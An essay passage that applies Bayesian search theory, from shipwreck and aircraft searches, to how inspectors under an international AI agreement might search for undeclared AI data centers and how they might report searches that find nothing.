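Stone also defends the method by pointing to SAROPS, the Coast Guard's planning software, which officers with no special training in Bayesian statistics use every day. The Coast Guard considers it one of its best operational programs. Daily use is good evidence that the method is practical. The Coast Guard could also settle whether the program's probabilities are well calibrated by taking all the searches it gave, say, a 70 to 80 percent chance of success and counting how many succeeded, but Stone cites no such count in the reply.

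### The true chance of a find

Hong distinguishes the subjective detection probability from the true detection probability. Planners divide their search hours to maximize the subjective probability, Σⱼ bⱼ(zⱼ) p(j), which averages the chance of a find over the whole map. The true probability is bₖ(zₖ), the chance of a find in cell k, where the object actually is.

The table is for a map with two cells, which have priors of 0.8 and 0.2. The detection probability in each cell is 1 − e^(−z) after z units of effort there. The table's values come from Hong's formulas for the plan that is best according to the map.

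| Total effort | Subjective probability | True, if in the likely cell | True, if in the unlikely cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 82% | 26% |
| 4 | 89% | 93% | 73% |
| 6 | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.7% | 99% |

With two units of effort, the searchers would announce a 71 percent chance of success. That figure is correct as an average, since about 71 percent of searches would succeed over many searches with well-calibrated priors of 0.8 and 0.2. In this particular search, the true chance is either 82 or 26 percent.

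Hong's 2023 paper proves that, under mild conditions, for any map the searchers choose, some other map would lead to a plan with a higher true chance of success at every moment. Here, raising the likely cell's prior from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the true chance after two units from 82 to 86 percent if the object is in that cell, but lowers it from 26 percent to zero if the object is in the other cell. Searchers can't tell whether the change is an improvement without knowing where the object is.

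That paper left open whether searchers can find the plan with the highest true chance at every moment. In the January 2026 paper, Hong argues that the problem is unsolvable. The only such plan puts all the effort on the object's actual location from the start, and a searcher who could write that plan down would not need to search. This argument is close to a tautology, and Hong says it should not count against Bayesian planning, since no other method could find the plan either.

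The last column of the table illustrates the 2026 paper's positive result, that the true detection probability approaches one as the effort grows, even when the map favors the wrong cell. Hong concludes that in a long search, the plan calculated to be optimal will in fact be close to optimal.

Besides a known detection function, the proof assumes that the object is stationary and somewhere on the map. If the object is off the map, the true probability stays at zero while the subjective probability still climbs toward one. The proof also assumes that effort is unlimited and that enough of it would eventually detect the object wherever it is. Hong notes that this last assumption fails if the detection function levels off below one, as it does when the beacons may be dead.

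The theorem also puts no bound on how long a search takes. On the two-cell map, a bad prior takes little extra effort to correct. Even if the object's cell had a prior of only 0.001, about 11.5 units of effort would give a 90 percent chance of finding it, compared with 6 in the table. But one unit there is enough to sweep one cell, and on a map with thousands of cells, the searchers may run out of money before they first reach the right one. The limit also doesn't show that the map was useful, because a plan that ignored the map and split the effort evenly between the two cells would reach the same limit.

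### Reading a stated 90 percent

Readers need to know whether a 90 percent figure is the probability that the search area contains the object (coverage) or the probability that the search would find the object if it were there (detection). If both are 90 percent, the chance of finding the object is 81 percent.

How far off a probability is likely to be depends on its source. The hikers' circles suggest that a 95 percent zone based on hundreds of similar cases is a few points too high. A detection probability measured in the same terrain, with the same kind of object, might be off by 10 or 15 points. Searchers' own impressions of their detection probability were off by an average of about 25 points in the field trials, in either direction, which makes them nearly worthless. Probabilities for deep-sea wrecks have no comparable record, so nobody knows how much to correct them.

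The detection probability should also allow for the chance that the search's assumptions are wrong, as Metron's did for failed beacons. Suppose a search has a 90 percent chance of detection if its assumptions hold and a 30 percent chance if they don't. If there is a 20 percent chance that they don't, the overall detection probability is 78 percent.

If that correction applies everywhere, it hardly affects where to look first, but it matters a great deal for declaring a place empty. If a place has a 50 percent chance of containing the object and a search there finds nothing, that chance falls to 9 percent with a detection probability of 90 percent, but only to 18 percent with a detection probability of 78 percent.

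## What would an empty search for undeclared AI compute show?

Several groups have drafted international agreements under which states would limit AI training and declare their large collections of AI chips. Under such an agreement, inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips. Many searches would find nothing, either because the state had no undeclared chips or because it had hidden them well.

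The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes its main limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and analysts express the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents.)

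In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider larger collections, of thousands of chips running for months. They separate checking what declared chips are doing from checking that there are no undeclared ones. A cheat would try to evade whichever check is weaker, so the regime is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, and excellent monitoring of declared data centers can't make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

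### Ways of looking

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the methods in eight proposals. Six include satellites, five include electricity records, five include whistleblower protection, and two have no method for finding hidden facilities. The 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford includes all three methods, plus aircraft and interviews.

| Method | What it could pick up | What could defeat it |
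|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial photographs | Cooling units, generators, substations | Small, underground or disguised sites |
| Thermal images | Steady heat, day and night | Heat that disperses in water, or other industry nearby |
| Electricity records | A large, constant load | A private power supply |
| Chip sales records | Chips with no known owner | Smuggling and false paperwork |
| Inspections | The chips themselves | Advance notice, or a site that nobody suspects |
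| Insiders | Knowledge of the project | A small, loyal staff |

AI chips give off so much heat that cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. The research organization Epoch AI looks for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and a substation, to tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories, according to its *Methodology*. This doesn't always work. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

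In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also suggest thermal imaging, because a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. The satellite company SatVu claims its thermal images show details as small as 3.5 meters by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. But Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

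Electricity records have a similar problem, because a large, constant load can make a building a candidate but can't show what is inside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and the U.S. government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

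Investigators can also use sales records to trace chips instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving on the order of a million untraced. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for ten sites of 100,000 each, so the records don't yet rule out even a very large hidden facility.

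### What has anyone measured?

Epoch AI's catalog provides the best measurement of how much AI compute outsiders can locate. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the catalog covered 13 large U.S. sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the catalog covered 44 percent of that capacity, across 86 sites. On 3 December 2026, the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

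This percentage differs from coverage in a Bayesian search. Epoch AI learns of most sites from announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then studies them with satellite images and permits. A hidden facility would appear in few of these sources, so the chance that the catalog includes it is probably far below 46 percent. Most of the other 54 percent of capacity isn't hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, leaves out most that opened before 2024, and hasn't got to the rest.

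The catalog's coverage is also uneven. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. Some uses of AI are even harder to see from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese surveillance, industry and military-related work need 45,000 H100-equivalents, but its author is least confident in this number, partly because military AI "leaves essentially no public trace."

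There is one small test of detection probability. In 2025 Joshua Clymer ran a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit depends on this single analysis. Four misses are also too few to show that the program can't recognize small sites, since a program that recognizes half of small sites would still miss all four one time in 16.

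Nobody was trying to hide those buildings. No one has published a measured detection probability for deliberately hidden data centers, so the figures in any calculation have to be guesses. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out," though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Rahman says the largest data centers can't be hidden and cites Epoch AI's work, but that work only shows that they are easy to find when their owners announce them and apply for permits.

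Baker and colleagues treat satellites, inspections and open sources as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They consider it unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work would be. The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did. With a staff of 30, the chance would be 26 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, since a state that watches its employees closely could keep all of them quiet at once.

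### When there may be nothing to find

Each empty sweep for a wreck makes other places more likely, because the wreck certainly exists. An undeclared facility may not exist, so an empty search also makes it more likely that there is no facility, and most of the probability taken from the searched places usually shifts to that possibility.

Let P be the prior probability that an undeclared facility exists, which is a judgment based on intelligence, the state's record and gaps in the chip records. Let q be the probability that the search misses the facility if it does exist. Inspectors can find nothing because the facility exists and they missed it, with probability Pq, or because there is no facility, with probability 1 − P. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists after an empty search is

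Pq / (1 − P + Pq)

The miss probability depends on three things:

q = 1 − coverage × (1 − s) × d

Here s is the chance that the method cannot detect this kind of site at all. Satellite cameras, for example, might be unable to detect a data center in a mine. The detection probability d now applies only to sites in the searched area that the method can detect. The table uses P = 0.2 and d = 0.9, and all its inputs are illustrative.

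| Search | Coverage | s | Miss probability q | Chance a facility exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method, no blind spot | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.4% |
| One method | 1 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 7.5% |
| One method | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 12% |
| One method, part of the country | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.595 | 13% |
| Two methods, separate blind spots | 1 | 0.25 each | 0.106 | 2.6% |
| Two methods, one shared blind spot | 1 | 0.25 | 0.258 | 6.0% |

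A blind spot that covers a quarter of the possibilities triples the remaining probability, from 2.4 to 7.5 percent. In the fourth row, inspectors have searched most of a country with a sensor that detects 90 percent of what it can see, yet the probability has fallen only from 20 to 13 percent.

For separate blind spots, the table multiplies the two miss probabilities, 0.325 × 0.325. This assumes that a quarter of the sites one method can't see are also invisible to the other. A shared blind spot works like beacons that may be dead. Both methods are blind to the same quarter of sites, so q is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01. More methods with the same blind spot would hardly help, since the probability that undeclared compute exists can't fall below 5.9 percent.

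Satellites and aircraft, for example, share a blind spot because both see only the outside of a building. Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity records as independent of photographs, which seems right for a large disguised building. But both methods would miss a very small site, or an underground one with its own generators. Inspectors have to work out which methods would fail for each kind of site.

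How low the probability needs to be is a political decision. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level a verifier might accept. With P = 0.2, inspectors reach that level if q is at most 0.44, so the single method with s = 0.25 is good enough if it covers the whole country. With P = 0.5, q must be at most 0.11. Inspectors can't get q that low with one method that has that blind spot, however often they repeat it, but they can with the two methods that have separate blind spots.

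Two governments may also agree on how strong the evidence from a search is and still disagree about whether the other side is cheating, because they started from very different priors. After an empty search with q = 0.325, a government that began with a 5 percent probability of cheating should be at 1.7 percent, and one that began at 50 percent should still be at 25 percent.

### Many sites, later sites and chosen sites

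A wreck is usually in one place, but someone hiding chips could spread them over many sites. Rahman modeled a developer who divides a training run among nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In Rahman's model, 101 such nodes, with about $91 million of hardware, could do as much computing in two years or less as went into training GPT-4. The resulting AI would be only as good as one trained normally with a little over a third of that computing. At about one kilowatt per chip, each node would draw up to about 16 kilowatts, which Rahman considers too little for heat or electricity monitoring to detect.

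Spreading compute across many sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they have an independent 2 percent chance of finding each of the 101 nodes, they have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If there is instead an even chance that their sensors can't detect such nodes at all, and a 4 percent chance of finding each node if they can, the average chance per node is still 2 percent, but the chance of finding at least one falls to 49 percent. Even if inspectors found a node, Rahman notes, they might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network. Finding one undeclared site would also be a reason to keep searching, unlike finding a wreck.

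An empty result also goes out of date. The Scorpion could not move into an area after Mizar had photographed it, but a state can start building a data center the month after the satellites pass. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Suppose that inspectors have reduced the probability that a state has a hidden facility to 7.5 percent, and that a state without one has a 5 percent chance each year of starting to operate one. If nobody looks again, the probability is back to 20 percent in less than three years.

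The chance of detection can also depend on when inspectors search. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Thermal cameras would probably not detect it in operation unless the water was shallow and calm, and acoustic sensors would do only slightly better. Its construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the cluster would need, and other ships and shore stations can track them by their transponders. Inspectors might have a high chance of detecting the project if they search while the ships are working, but almost no chance a year later.

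Teague and colleagues think a cheat would be less likely to build underwater than underground or in a disguised industrial building, partly because underwater hardware is harder to maintain. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often fix such faults by hand.

The largest difference from a wreck is that a facility's owner chooses the site and may know how inspectors will look for it. In the formula, s is the chance that the facility is of a kind the search method can't see, and this may be much higher than the share of ordinary data centers of that kind. Suppose satellites can't see a quarter of ordinary sites, and there is an even chance that the owner knows this weakness and can afford to build a site they can't see. Then s is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625, and a complete search with d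 = 0.9 that finds nothing leaves a 14 percent chance that a facility exists, compared with 7.5 percent if s were 0.25.

Hiding has drawbacks, though, which limit how high s can go. Baker and colleagues point out that a state building underwater to hide from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this, whose employees could reveal the project. A search can therefore be useful without finding anything if it forces cheats into projects that are slower, smaller, more expensive or known to more people.

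### Do the lessons of the wrecks carry over?

The bent metal found near the Scorpion suggests that searchers should follow up weak clues early, at least when doing so takes few resources. A search for undeclared data centers would have to adjust this approach somewhat, because many innocent buildings could also produce weak clues.

Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial buildings, each equally likely to contain the single hidden facility. With P = 0.2, each building has a probability of 0.02 percent. If one has a clue that is 20 times as common at hidden facilities as elsewhere, such as unexpectedly large cooling units, its probability rises only to 0.4 percent, which is too low for any inspector to demand entry. A clue with the same ratio would have raised the probability for the area around the Scorpion's metal from 10 percent to 69 percent.

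Following up all such clues together is much more worthwhile. If every hidden facility shows the clue, and 5 percent of innocent buildings do too, checking the roughly 50 buildings that show it is as informative as checking all 1,000. If electricity records then rule out 95 percent of the innocent ones, only two or three of those remain. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for handling ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns or partial penalties.

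Clues about a facility also come from a party that can react to the search. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is evidence, and Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear agreements others can presume a violation from it. But owners can also fake evidence. In testimony to the U.S. Congress in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described how smugglers of Nvidia chips, warned of an inspection, had used duplicate serial numbers to deceive the inspectors. The Air France and MH370 searchers lost days or weeks to accidental false signals, and an owner could create false signals deliberately, by putting up suspicious but empty buildings to waste the inspectors' time.

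The search for Air France 447 suggests going back over cleared areas when everywhere else has turned out empty, but this reasoning mostly fails for a facility that may not exist. The table compares a wreck equally likely to be in region A or B with a facility that has a 10 percent chance of being in each. Inspectors sweep A, then B, with a detection probability of 0.9 and no blind spots.

| | Wreck in A | Wreck in B | Facility in A | Facility in B | No facility |
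|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| After an empty sweep of A | 9% | 91% | 1.1% | 11% | 88% |
| After an empty sweep of B | 50% | 50% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 98% |

The empty sweep of B raises the probability that the wreck is in A from 9 percent back to 50 percent. The probability that a facility is in A barely changes, because nearly all the probability B loses goes to "no facility." Inspectors who kept returning to A because they had found nothing in B would be assuming that a facility exists, which is what they were supposed to find out.

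The Air France lesson does apply if the inspectors have good evidence that something is missing. Suppose that chip records show a gap so large that they put P at 0.95. A complete search with s = 0.25 and d = 0.9 then leaves the probability at 86 percent, so the inspectors should conclude that the search probably missed the facility. This is much more like searching for a wreck, but not quite the same, because the missing chips may be broken, in storage or scattered among small owners, in which case there is no hidden data center to find.

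Another part of the lesson carries over whatever the prior is. A second search should use a method that can work where the first one failed, as sonar could when the beacons were dead. In the illustrative search with s = 0.25, a facility that escaped the first sweep has a 77 percent chance of being in the blind spot, so repeating the sweep has only a 1.6 percent chance of finding a facility. A different method with a separate blind spot has a 5.1 percent chance, about three times as high.

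The lesson of MH370, to test the assumptions behind the search map, applies best to undeclared AI compute. A search for it would start by assuming that the facility is large, above ground, connected to the grid and in one place. Those assumptions describe the data centers that companies build when they have no reason to hide them. A facility that differed in any of these ways could be outside the map, much as MH370 could be if somebody glided it beyond the searched band.

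Inspectors could test part of this on declared data centers, much as Davey and colleagues tested their method on flights whose positions they knew. An agreement would give inspectors a list of the declared sites. They could keep the list from their image analysts, then count how many of the large sites and how many of the small ones the analysts found.

None of the declared data centers in that test would be disguised, so it has the same kind of weakness as the MH370 test, which left out the descent. Inspectors could make the test more realistic by asking a cooperating state to disguise some of its own sites and bury the power lines without telling the analysts. This would be expensive, and a state trying to cheat might still think of a better way to hide its sites.

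The tests would also need repeating, for reasons that don't apply to an aircraft. An owner who learns that inspectors look for cooling towers can avoid using them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall as algorithms improve. A search that could reliably detect every facility big enough to matter in one year may not be good enough a few years later, even if the sensors and buildings haven't changed.

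### What to publish with an empty result

Inspectors who report only that they found no undeclared data centers would leave other governments guessing at the detection probability, as Ocean Infinity did with MH370. A useful report might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The areas searched held 60% of the prior probability, according to a map that the inspectors drew up before the search |
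| Tested detection probability | Analysts found 36 of 40 declared sites above 10 megawatts in a blind test. Nobody tested smaller or disguised sites |
| Shared blind spots | Photographs and electricity records would both miss underground sites with their own power, and nodes of a few dozen chips |
| Date | Satellites took the images between 3 March and 20 May. The electricity records end on 31 March |

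Inspectors should measure coverage by how likely a facility was to be in the places they searched, and report the area searched separately. Empty desert could make up 60 percent of a country's land and contain almost none of the places where anyone would build a data center. The map of these probabilities is a judgment, so the inspectors should also publish how they made it. A government with a different map can then calculate its own figure.

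The detection result should include the number of trials and the kinds of site tested, because 36 out of 40 is much better evidence than 9 out of 10, and neither is evidence about kinds of site left out of the trials. At present, governments can't check some of the tools. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, one leading satellite-based model, from the firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying clients.

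Nobody can measure s, so the inspectors should describe the blind spots and let each government choose its own value for s. With the example's coverage of 0.6 and detection probability of 0.9, a government that sets s at 0.25 gets a miss probability of 0.595, and one that sets it at 0.5 gets 0.73. If both start from P = 0.2, the empty search lowers their estimates to 13 and 15 percent respectively. The inspectors would do better to publish the inputs to q than a single probability that the state is complying, because that probability also depends on P, which each government has to judge for itself.

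Publishing a search's physical blind spots, such as small or underground sites, would do little to help a capable state cheat, because they are already in the open literature. Revealing which districts the satellites skipped or when inspectors will next visit would be more sensitive. Inspectors could keep these details secret and still publish the total coverage and the dates of completed searches.

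The dates should be those of the observations, since the report may come out months later. If different methods stopped on different days, as in the example, the result is only as recent as the oldest data it depends on. A data center that began drawing power on 1 April would not appear in those electricity records, and the photographs from May would not reveal it either if it looked like an ordinary warehouse.
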